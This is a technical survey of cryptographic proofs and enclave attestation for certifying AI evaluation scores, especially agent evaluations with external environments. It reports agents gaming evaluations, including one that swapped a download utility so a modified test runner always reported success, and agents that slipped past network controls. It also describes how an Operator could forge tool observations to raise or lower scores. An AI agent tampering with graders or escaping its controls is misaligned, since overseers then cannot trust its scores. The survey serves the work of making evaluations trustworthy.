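# Verifying AI agent evaluations when tools, websites and human testers lie outside the proof

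## What can a proof or an enclave certify about an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation tests an AI model and gives it a score, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly, the rate at which it produces toxic text, or the number of software bugs it repairs. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them. Many models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output) on its own servers. An outsider who doubts a closed model's score can send the same questions again, but cannot tell whether the model answering is the one that earned the score.

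The party that runs the evaluation, the Operator, is often the developer itself and could gain from a false result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the crudest way to cheat, which is to invent the outputs or the average. An Operator can also test a large model and then sell access to a smaller one. The Verifier, who checks the result without having watched the run, needs to find out whether the run took place as described, with this model, these questions and these answers, and whether the score means what the Operator claims. Cryptography and secure hardware can help establish whether the run took place as described, but they can't repair a bad test. South and colleagues concede that their certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

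### Terms

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights (the weights hash) and keep the weights secret. If the developer later swaps in other weights, their hash won't match the published one.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing chosen inputs. For a language model, it might show that the Operator holds weights with a given hash and that those weights turn a given prompt into a given output.

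An enclave is a part of a computer, sometimes a whole virtual machine, that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. An attestation is a statement about the enclave, signed with a key that the hardware protects. It lists which code the enclave loaded and which data that code reported.

An agent is a model that works in steps. It outputs an action, such as a command to run or a page to open, receives an observation, and then outputs the next action. The harness is the software that passes text between the model and its tools and keeps this loop running. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions, and may include files, programs, websites, simulated customers and real people. The trace is the ordered record of outputs, tool calls and observations in one run. A grader, which can be a script,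 another model or a person, scores the finished run.

In a test of bug fixing, the environment might be a copy of a faulty program on a test machine, the observations might be the program's error messages, and the grader might be a set of checks that the repaired program must pass. A multiple-choice exam is much simpler, because the harness shows a question, the model outputs a letter, and the grader compares it with the answer key. Researchers first developed the methods for certifying evaluations on these simpler tests.

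### One proof per answer

South and colleagues built what they describe as the first end-to-end system for proving evaluation results of arbitrary machine-learning models. The Operator begins by converting the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations that a proof system can check. A setup step derives two keys from the circuit, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The Operator then runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and keeps each question $x_i$ with its output $f(x_i)$. Only after that comes the expensive part, and it can wait: for each pair the Operator computes a proof $\pi_i$, with the weights $W$ as a secret input, and publishes

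$$(x_i,\; f(x_i),\; \pi_i,\; H(W)),$$

where $H(W)$ is the weights hash. The hash has to be the same in every entry. Otherwise the Operator could answer each question with whichever model happened to get it right, and every single proof would still be valid.

The simplest way to turn these entries into a score is to publish the whole bundle with the checking key and let the Verifier count the correct answers. This exposes every output, so a competitor could train a copycat model on them. It also allows audits that the Operator never planned. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much better results on white and male faces than on others.

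An Operator who wants to keep the outputs private can compute one further proof, $\Pi$, that all the individual proofs are valid, that they share one weights hash, and that the score follows from the outputs. The public claim is then only $(\Pi, H(W), \text{score})$. The Verifier can no longer see the individual answers and has to read the scoring code instead, because the proof would be valid even if the Operator had correctly applied a bad scoring rule.

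The weights hash remains useful after the evaluation. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove it, and the proof must include the hash published with the score. Random challenges give a probabilistic guarantee with a fraction of the computation needed to prove every answer.

In 2024 the method worked only for small models. A small image classifier needed 3.1 seconds per proof. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters in this experiment, proving one inference took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. A language model needs one inference for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. Even 500 questions with one-token answers would therefore have taken one such prover 16 days. Memory was the tighter limit. South and colleagues used a toolkit called EZKL. *NanoZK*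 (2026), which compares EZKL with a newer proof system, reports that EZKL ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once the model's internal width reached 512.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Proving has since become several orders of magnitude faster, with most of the improvement coming recently. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for production. It cited one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, and another, zkLLM, that needs 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion version. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388.3 seconds for an inference on the 7-billion model. A 2025 preprint gives 150 seconds per token on a single processor core for Llama-3 8B, but the preprint describes no experimental setup, according to noze's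 *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, so the number is hard to use.

In November 2026 the developer Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype. Its test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100, a data-centre GPU, proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up just under 19 megabytes, and a Verifier can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The article gives the overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of normal inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Normal inference here means reading a prompt, which takes less time per token than writing a reply.

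Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof by default covers a single output token, the model's top choice after a window of text. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would take a little under 80 minutes to prove the answers to 500 questions that each fill the 1,024-token window. This compares with the 16 days for nanoGPT, even though the model has 1.6 million times as many parameters. Longer tasks may not fit, because a single error log can exceed the 1,024-token limit, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists among the restrictions that Anthropic acknowledges.

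Solberg's own system, Sable, handles longer texts. On one GPU, it takes 92.5 seconds to prove the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on a 4,096-token sequence, and 398 seconds on a 16,384-token sequence. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's serving engine. At public GPU prices, a proof for the shorter sequence costs 6.4 cents, so 500 of them would cost $32.

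Sable also proves that the reply stopped where it should have and, when the model picks its words partly at random, that the picks follow from a seed the server didn't choose. An Operator who controls the seed can rerun a question until the answer comes out right, and every run would be a genuine computation. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends the present version for open-weight models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but doesn't check random sampling.

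Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model. Production models use floating-point arithmetic, where the result can change with the order in which the GPU adds numbers. One changed token then changes everything after it. A proof needs a function with a single right answer, so the prover defines one in integers, and the certified score is the integer model's. How closely that model matches the original depends on the measure. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, while integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models lose at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position.

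The certificate describes the product if the Operator serves the integer model to customers. If the Operator serves the floating-point original instead, the certificate describes only a similar model, and someone has to argue that the difference is harmless.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the substitution. The model runs unchanged, and a background process later proves a random sample of the computation, within the rounding error of floating-point arithmetic. In the default setting, a reply can pass even if just under half of its generated tokens break the sampling rule. That threshold may be strict enough for Song's concern, a provider who saves money by serving a cheaper model, but it is much too loose for a test score. A model may reason for several hundred tokens before it states its answer, and an Operator has to change only one token to alter that answer. Song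 lists small tampering with output tokens among the things the system does not protect against. The work is also at an early stage. Song is a single independent researcher, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Running the test in an enclave

A proof rests on mathematics, so it requires no trust in the machine that produced it, whereas an enclave does require that trust. The Operator runs the model in more or less the usual way, and the hardware signs a statement about what ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a developer who won't share the weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and test data. The run then goes as follows.

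1. The enclave boots from a published software image and generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation that contains a fingerprint of the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor compare the fingerprint with that of an image they trust, which anyone can rebuild from published scripts, and check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them, and both upload their files.
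4. The enclave runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, so that malicious code hidden in either of them can't interfere with the rest. The test code outputs one aggregated result.
5. The hardware signs another attestation, which binds the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to that result. The enclave publishes it in a transparency log, a public register of such statements.

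A customer can later talk to the model in an enclave that first checks the model's hash against the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the response, the model and its score.

In this design the developer never sees the questions and so can't prepare the model for them. The public Verifier doesn't see them either. It has only the hash of the test in the log, which isn't enough to judge whether the questions were hard or relevant, so it depends on the auditor and the regulator for that judgment.

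Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each so that it would fit in memory. They sent it 500 prompts each from MMLU, a summarization benchmark and a benchmark for toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a rented GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
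|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, measures only the effect on price of running without a GPU. It divides $2.61 by $0.12, and neither of those runs used an enclave. The enclave multiplies the price by a further 2.2, mainly because the Operator has to rent a larger machine. An Operator who moves an evaluation from a GPU into this enclave therefore pays $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much.

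The accuracy row shows that the certified model also scored 7.5 percentage points below the one on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a different context size. Their protocol includes a preparation step for this situation, in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small version came from the large one. This attestation doesn't certify that the original model would get the same score.

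Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with enclave support to bring the overhead down to about five times. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used such hardware: Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, together with an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. Their software treats an evaluation as a function,

$$\text{metric} = \text{Eval}(M, M_{\text{tok}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

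with the model, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the test set as inputs. It hashes all three and the resulting metric, and adds an attestation from the GPU about its own firmware and settings. The processor's security hardware then produces a signed statement that covers all of this. The models were again small by current standards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they ran at full precision on a GPU.

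Large datasets need extra care, because they stay on an ordinary disk outside the enclave, where the Operator could alter a record between the moment the software hashes the file and the moment it reads the record. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record $b$ at the moment of use and multiply the results together:

$$\text{MSH} = \prod_{b} h(b)^{m_b},$$

where $m_b$ counts how often record $b$ occurs. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the program may read the records at random. Each record carries its position number into the hash, which exposes any swap. This protection is expensive. It added about 60% to the running time of a preprocessing task, against 0.4% when the data fitted into the enclave's memory. Exam questions usually fit. Training corpora often don't.

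Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their baseline is a TDX machine without PAL\*M, so the percentage excludes the overhead of TDX itself. But the factor of 48 in the earlier prototype came mostly from slow processors, and 11% is far below the factors of 41 to 94 for proofs. Attesting an exam now adds little overhead for a model that fits on one such GPU. It is less clear that this holds for larger models, because in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as a limit.

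All these attestations can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the signing keys or tampered with the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly leave physical attacks and side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use, out of scope.

### Inputs fixed before the run

These designs all certify the same kind of test, in which the model answers fixed questions, a grader checks the answers, and nothing outside replies to the model during the run. In the scheme of South and colleagues, each question $x_i$ is a public input to the proof. Schnabl and colleagues load the test data into the enclave before the model produces its first token, and in PAL\*M the test set is an argument of the evaluation function. A certificate can identify every input because every input already exists when the run begins.

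South and colleagues tested a case near the limit of this arrangement when they ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks whose grader has to execute the code that the model writes. If the Operator publishes that code, the Verifier can run it. If the code is to stay private, the Operator must also prove that a program ran correctly and produced the stated output, which South and colleagues consider much harder. PAL\*M also comes near the limit, since it can attest a chat session as well as an exam. The attestation covers the queries, the responses and their order, but not who wrote the queries. In the experiments, the queries came from a prepared dataset.

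In an agent evaluation, some of the model's input is generated during the run, in response to the model's actions. Engineers can run some environments inside the enclave with the agent. A Web Proof (a co-signed transcript of an encrypted web session) can show which server sent some of the outside responses. The systems for proving inference do neither. FlashProve-Next treats tool responses as part of the secret input to its proof, and Song lists the truth of external tool outputs as a non-goal. An Operator could write those responses by hand and still obtain a valid proof.

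## What goes wrong when the environment is outside the proof?

Suppose an online shop overcharges some customers for delivery, and an agent has to find and repair the fault in the shop's software. The source files are in a code repository inside a container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves like a small separate computer. The agent can edit the files and run commands there. It can download code libraries from a package registry, a public server that distributes them, and open one live web page, which documents the library that calculates delivery prices. It can also question a simulated customer, a second language model instructed to play someone who was overcharged. When the agent stops, a test script runs the software on sample orders and reports a pass or a fail.

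| Part | Who supplies it | Who runs it during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Operator | Operator |
| Code repository in a container | Author of the test | Operator |
| Package registry | An outside organisation | The same organisation |
| Live web page | The library's maintainers, who can edit it at any time | The maintainers' web host |
| Simulated customer | Author of the test, who writes its instructions | Operator, or a model company that the Operator pays |
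| Test script | Author of the test | Operator |

The Operator runs most of these parts. It doesn't run the registry or the web page, but their responses reach the model only through the harness, which it does run. The Operator can therefore change any observation before the model reads it.

### The loop in symbols

At step $t$, the model $M$ with weights $W$ reads the history $h_t$, which contains the task and everything that has passed between the model and its tools so far, and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment $E$ is in some state $s_t$. It returns an observation $o_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the harness appends the action and the observation to the history:

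$$a_t = M_W(h_t), \qquad (o_t,\, s_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t).$$

After $T$ steps the history is the trace $\tau$, and the grader $G$ computes the score from the trace and the final state:

$$R = G(\tau, s_T).$$

In the shop example, $s_t$ includes the files in the repository, the contents of the registry, the current text of the web page and the customer model's memory of the conversation. When the agent edits a file, $s_{t+1}$ includes the edit, but the observation may only confirm that the file was saved.

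*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in nearly the same way but treats each tool as a fixed function from one string to another. This leaves out the state, which an evaluation needs because the command that runs the shop's software returns different results before and after the repair. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) records a run as two lists, one of tool calls with their results and one of environment states. Graders differ in how much of this they use. The shop's test script needs only the final files. In *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders automatically, the grader receives the trace, the initial state, the final state or some combination, depending on the benchmark.

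### What the model proofs establish

Suppose the Operator proves every model step. Each proof then establishes that $a_t = M_W(h_t)$ for weights with the published hash. It doesn't establish that $(o_t, s_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t)$. The observation enters the next proof as part of the input $h_{t+1}$, which that proof takes as given. Together, the proofs show only that if the observations $o_0, \dots, o_{T-1}$ arrived, the model with this hash responded with the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$.

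The Operator can supply any text as observations and the proofs will still pass, because each action is still the model's response to the text it received. The Verifier can't check the observations against a list fixed before the run, as it could with exam questions, because they depend on what the agent does.

The score also depends on the Operator running the grader correctly. The Operator could prove this too, but that proof would also take $s_T$ as an input.

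Enclaves have the same limit. *INTCC* (2026), a framework for enclaves that users keep interacting with after launch, points out that attestation authenticates an enclave's initial state but can't approve later interactions in advance. Even a signed log of the later messages, like PAL\*M's record of a chat session, shows only that the messages arrived.

Current practice doesn't yet address this problem. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts inside an enclave with an H100 GPU. The model used no tools. To protect the prompts, the design lets hidden code call only functions that can't send data out of the enclave. An agent has to send requests to a package registry, so adding tools would require relaxing one of the design's main protections.

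Grigor and colleagues prove that sound proofs for the model and for each tool combine into a sound proof for the agent's output. But they assume that every external component behaves as specified, and they place collusion between a component and the host outside their scope. These assumptions suit the agents they consider, which call commercial services that the host doesn't own. In an evaluation, however, the host is the Operator, which often owns the tool servers too and can then make them deviate from their specification without another party's help.

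### Two false scores from genuine model steps

In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider may fabricate tool observations to steer what the agent does next. Two constructed cases show how this could raise or lower a score.

In the shop example, an Operator who wants a high score could tamper with the registry's reply. When the agent asks for the delivery library's release notes, the Operator's server adds a paragraph about a known rounding problem, with four lines of code that avoid it. These lines repair the shop's fault. The model recognises that they fit and copies them into the right file, and the test script reports a pass. The weights hash is correct and every action is the model's own. If the agent could repair 40 of 100 such faults unaided, and 30 more with hints like this one, the certified score would be 70%. A customer who bought the model because of that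 score would have one that repairs only 40%, because the real registry doesn't supply hints.

An Operator may also want a low score. Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer, and a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Suppose the agent finds the weakness in the target machine and sends a working attack, but the tool server drops the attack and returns a timeout message. The agent tries two other approaches, gets two more timeouts, and reports that it couldn't get in, so the grader records a failure. Again every model step is genuine, and the model hasn't hidden any ability.

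Lowering a score takes less skill than raising it, because a hint has to contain something useful, while the Operator can fake an error message without knowing the solution. The message may not even need to be false. Fu and colleagues observe that malicious code that tries to download software with a program called curl has no effect on a machine without curl. An Operator who removes curl from the container before the test therefore lowers the score with an accurate error message.

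The Operator can also rehearse, because running the model takes far less computation than proving a run. It can try twenty versions of a hint, see which one the model picks up, and compute proofs only for the run with the score it wants. Grigor and colleagues guard against a related trick by requiring an authentic output to come from an actual run of the agent, not from a plausible trace constructed offline. That requirement excludes rehearsed runs only if someone can show that the tool results came from the real tools.

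### Iago attacks

Computer security has an older form of this problem. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) studies programs that run on an operating system they can't trust. A protection layer stops the operating system from reading or changing the program's memory, as an enclave does. But the program still relies on the operating system for ordinary services, such as providing more memory or the time of day, and acts on whatever it returns, so a malicious operating system can harm the program through its replies.

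Checkoway and Shacham showed that an operating system could take over a program just by choosing the values it returned to the program, even if the program did nothing except request 100 bytes of memory. The operating system returned addresses that made the program overwrite its own data, so it never had to touch that memory itself. From there, it could get the program to carry out any computation. The researchers assumed an idealised protection layer rather than attacking a particular product, and concluded that even a perfect layer doesn't secure the program by itself.

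Unlike the two cases above, their attacks exploit return values in ways unrelated to what those values are supposed to mean. Checkoway and Shacham contrast this with earlier work by Ports and Garfinkel, who worried about an operating system that supplies false content, such as a wrong time or an altered file. False content is closer to the agent's situation, since a forged web page misleads the agent through its content.

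A program can defend itself by checking each value before using it. Checkoway and Shacham doubted how widely this would work. To check the operating system's answers about memory, the checking code might need a complete model of how the system manages memory, and it would then be doing much of the same work. They thought this defence better suited to specialised programs with a narrow, carefully considered interface to the outside. An agent has about the widest interface possible, because it accepts any text, and no rule determines which replies from a customer are correct.

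*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) treats enclave programs and AI agents in one framework, which compares the system under attack with a reference system. For an agent, the reference follows the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in the content it reads. The agent has relative integrity if, whenever an attacker can cause a sequence of trusted inputs and effects in the agent, some attacker can cause the same sequence in the reference.

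Dongol's example is an agent told to pay an invoice. If hidden text makes the agent send a second payment to Mallory, the agent fails the criterion, since no invoice makes the reference pay twice. If hidden text changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes, because the attacker could have got the same payment from the reference by writing Mallory in the payee field. Dongol deliberately excludes attacks that work equally well on the reference, but they matter just as much for an evaluation. An agent that ignored every hidden instruction would still read the doctored release notes as information about a library and copy the four lines.

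### Source integrity

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the missing property a name and describes it in a setting simple enough to see exactly where the proof ends. A trading agent wants to place an order for a client. A risk agent has to confirm that the order doesn't exceed a cap of $10 million, without learning the amount. The trading agent first publishes a commitment to the amount $v$,

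$$C = vP + rQ,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a random number. The commitment hides $v$, and the agent can't later claim that it contains a different amount. The agent then proves that it knows values $v$ and $r$ that produce $C$ and satisfy $0 \le v \le \text{cap}$.

A dishonest agent can't produce a valid proof that a $12.5 million order is below the cap, but it can commit to $7.35 million instead. That number is below the cap, so the proof is valid, even though the order in the database is still for $12.5 million. According to Gopalakrishna, the proof binds the statement to the committed value but can't by itself show that this value equals the one in the system of record, where the real value is kept. Source integrity is the property that the two values are equal.

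Agent evaluations have the same gap. An Operator can hash the trace and prove every model step against that hash, which stops it from changing an observation afterwards. But the hash doesn't show that the registry or web page ever sent the text that the Operator put into the trace. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) makes a parallel point about outputs, that a proof of correct computation is still valid when the model's output is a confident falsehood.

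Gopalakrishna describes two arrangements that narrow the gap. In the preferred one, the proving software runs next to the database, and the database signs the commitment. In the other, the database sends the agent the value with a signature that covers the commitment. Both require the source to cooperate by signing, and the author of an ordinary web page doesn't sign anything for a Verifier.

An enclave can help show which program read the value. Gopalakrishna puts a hash of the commitment into the enclave's attestation and a hash of the attestation into the proof, so that nobody can replace either one without invalidating the pair. The Verifier then knows which program produced the commitment, but not what input the program received. An AWS Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own and reaches the database through the host machine, which the Operator may control. The enclave therefore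 needs an encrypted connection all the way to the database, and the data it uses to authenticate the database must be part of the attested program. Otherwise the host could connect it to a fake database.

Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but hasn't built it. The experiments used a mock attestation authority whose root key anyone can derive, so they show that the messages and checks fit together but don't test security on real hardware. The paper's account of the gap is more persuasive. A proof about the size of an order takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and about one millisecond to check, yet Gopalakrishna still regards source integrity, rather than the computation needed for proving, as the limiting factor. Proofs about whole language models take far more computation, but reducing it wouldn't help with false inputs either.

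### Can the Verifier simply read the trace?

A sceptic may reply that much of this needs no new cryptography, because the Operator can publish the trace and the Verifier can read it and reject the run if the observations look wrong.

That would catch crude forgeries. Release notes for a general delivery library shouldn't contain code that fits one shop's files, and a reader can compare the notes with those on the public registry. A reader would notice a test in which every connection failed. Contradictions also stand out, for example when the agent saves a file and reads back different contents.

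A careful Operator would avoid all of these. Suppose an honest simulated customer complains of paying 12 euros for delivery instead of 6. A forged reply might add that it happened only when the order went out in two parcels. This detail leads the agent straight to the faulty line, but it's also the sort of thing a real customer might mention. False errors are just as easy to disguise. Timeouts occur in honest runs, and if the agent makes 40 tool calls, one false timeout at the decisive moment gives an error rate of 2.5%. The Operator can also leave something out. If the registry's reply omits the newest version of the library, which fixes the fault, the agent loses its easiest solution even though every line in the trace may be true.

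Some manipulation never appears in the trace. Fu and colleagues describe an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. Besides its stated job, the script creates a directory without authorisation, and a later cleanup step deletes the directory before the task ends. The log contains only the call to the script, and the final files show no sign of the directory, so a reader with both would judge the run secure. In the shop example, a similar script in the container, presented as an installation check, could correct the delivery fault, and the agent would get credit for a repair it didn't make.

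The trace misses this because it records the history $h_t$ and not the state $s_t$. A commitment labelled "state" may have the same limit. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), for instance, the state that the agent hashes after each turn consists of the earlier queries, actions and tool outputs, which the formulas above call the history. Fu and colleagues address this by monitoring the environment during the run. Recording everything after each step would often require too many resources, so they record only the facts that the test's rules refer to, such as whether a certain directory exists. This helps an honest evaluator catch a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't restrain a dishonest Operator, who also runs the monitoring software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that verification go beyond a log and also bind the identity of the environment and the origin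 of each measurement, where possible before the run starts.

A reader can check more of the trace when there is something to compare it with. The author of the test supplied the original repository files, so the Verifier can repeat the agent's commands on a fresh copy and see whether they produce the same repaired files. This would expose the helpful script. The Verifier can also look up which versions existed in the registry on the day of the test, if the registry keeps such records. The live page may have changed since the run, and a difference between the trace and today's page doesn't show who caused it. Running the simulated customer again may produce a different reply even if the Operator was honest.

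## Which environments can be run inside an enclave or a proof?

The most direct way to guard against false observations is to run the environment under the same attestation as the model. In the shop example, the harness, the code repository, the simulated customer and the test script would all run inside an enclave, so the Operator couldn't change a tool's reply before it reached the model. The attestation would cover the environment's step, $(o_t, s_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t)$, as well as the model's step, $a_t = M_W(h_t)$.

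A code repository is easy to run inside an enclave, a desktop computer is harder but possible, and a live website can't be run inside one.

### What the attestation has to cover

An attestation helps the Verifier only if it identifies every part of the environment that could affect the score. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to attest the contents of a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole operating system. At launch, the hardware hashes the machine's initial memory. While the machine runs, the Linux kernel can hash the files that programs open and add each hash to an append-only register. For containers, the host supplies a policy with the hashes of the permitted images. The attestation includes a hash of this policy, and software inside the machine checks the policy against that hash before starting any container. The Verifier compares all these hashes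 with those of copies it trusts.

The launch hash alone would miss much of an evaluation, because the harness loads task files and databases later.

| Part | What the attestation should contain | What an Operator could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Hash of each image | Remove a program the agent needs, or add a script that repairs the fault |
| Starting database | Hash of its contents before each task | Correct a record that the agent is supposed to correct |
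| Task files | Hash of the instructions and source files | Add a hint or substitute an easier task |
| Random seeds | The seeds and where they came from | Repeat the run until a lucky seed comes up |
| Network rules | List of permitted destinations | Open a route to a server that supplies answers |
| Simulated user | Weights hash, prompt and sampling settings | Make the customer more or less helpful |
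| Grader | Hash of the code and expected answers | Accept a wrong repair or reject a right one |

If the enclave generates its own seeds, the Operator can restart it until the result looks good. The Verifier could instead send a seed after the Operator has committed to everything else in the table.

Network rules limit which services an agent can reach, but not how it uses them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got past network controls through flaws in a package mirror they were allowed to use. In other tests, agents installed a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software for deployment, sends the agent's outgoing traffic through a logging proxy that allows connections only to image and package registries. With such a log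 inside the enclave, the Verifier could at least look for misuse of permitted services.

A hash also identifies a part without describing it. Imamura points out that a verifier who can neither rebuild nor download a closed program learns only that something with a certain hash is running. Anyone can inspect the files of a public benchmark, but with a private one the verifier depends on the test's author or an auditor, as in the exam protocol of Schnabl and colleagues.

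### Protecting the grader from the agent

The hardware keeps the Operator out, but the agent runs inside the enclave and may try to change its own score. In one case that Houlamy and colleagues describe, an agent replaced a download utility in its container. When the test setup later used that utility, it received a modified test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. In an enclave, the score would have been false even with a genuine attestation of the starting state.

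The SplitBench framework copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and runs it there. A separate component holds the expected answers, sends only the test inputs to that environment, and scores the outputs it returns. Code that takes over the test environment can't forge a pass, because the expected answers never enter it.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design, and the new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts. The old graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but a task had to reject its attacks to count as converted. In a harder test with agents that could read the grading code, SplitBench rejected 75% of attempts, and most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

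SplitBench assumes that the isolation around its components works. *BenchShield* (2026), which monitors benchmarks for cheating by agents, also treats the evaluation host, its operating system and its container software as trusted. An Operator who controls that host could rewrite either system's verdict. An evaluation therefore needs the enclave to protect it from the Operator and a separate grader to protect it from the agent.

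*Claw-Eval* (2026) puts the grading scripts and reference answers into the container only after the agent has stopped, so that the agent can't read them. But an Operator who supplies the grader that late could choose one to suit the result. The Operator can rule this out, and still keep the grader hidden from the agent, by committing to the grader's hash before the run and loading the files afterwards.

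### Systems that run agents in enclaves

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the system closest to what an evaluation needs. Omega is meant for agents whose model, code, tools and data come from different parties. Everything runs in one confidential virtual machine based on AMD's SEV-SNP processor technology, with an H100 GPU in confidential mode for the model.

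A small monitor at the machine's highest privilege level checks the rest of the software during startup. The software that manages the agents runs at the middle level, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. An agent has no network connection of its own. When it calls a tool, the management software checks the call against a policy and then forwards or refuses it. The policy may limit which tools the agent can use, their arguments or the number of calls. The management software records each call and decision in a log in which any later change can be detected.

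Omega attests the platform once, then adds a shorter report for each task that covers the model, the agent's data, the policy, the input and the result. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. The input and output added about 0.2 seconds, and Omega can reuse most of the earlier attestations. A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

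Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on WebArena, a benchmark with six websites that the evaluator hosts. They left out two sites, GitLab and the map, because they needed an external server or had unresolved problems. Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than ordinary containers, excluding measurement time. The prototype lacked the separation between privilege levels and the checked startup. They estimated that the separation would slow Omega by no more than 0.03%, but this estimate doesn't show that the separation would withstand an agent trying to alter the log.

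*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger separation, running the agent, the model and each outside application in separate confidential virtual machines. Each owner checks the attestation of its machine before sending it any secrets, and the machines check each other before they exchange data through memory that the host can't read. This arrangement would suit an evaluation in which the developer supplies the model, the test's author supplies the environment and an auditor supplies the grader.

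AgenTEE's overhead was 4.1% to 5.1% compared with ordinary processes. But it relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, for which no commercial hardware existed when Abdollahi and colleagues published. They used a prototype on a small development board, with models of up to one billion parameters and no GPU. One request to the larger model took 290 seconds for a chatbot and 485 seconds for a travel planner, so an agent that needed 40 such planning steps would run for more than five hours. The measurements covered only the agent's machine and the model's machine, so they don't show how much overhead a third machine with a busy environment would add.

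*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how a developer can give users evidence that a safety filter checks an agent's responses. The developer puts the open-source filter into a public wrapper program and starts it in an AWS Nitro enclave. The hardware hashes the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and passes its responses through the filter. For each response, the enclave signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the input $x$ and the response $r$.

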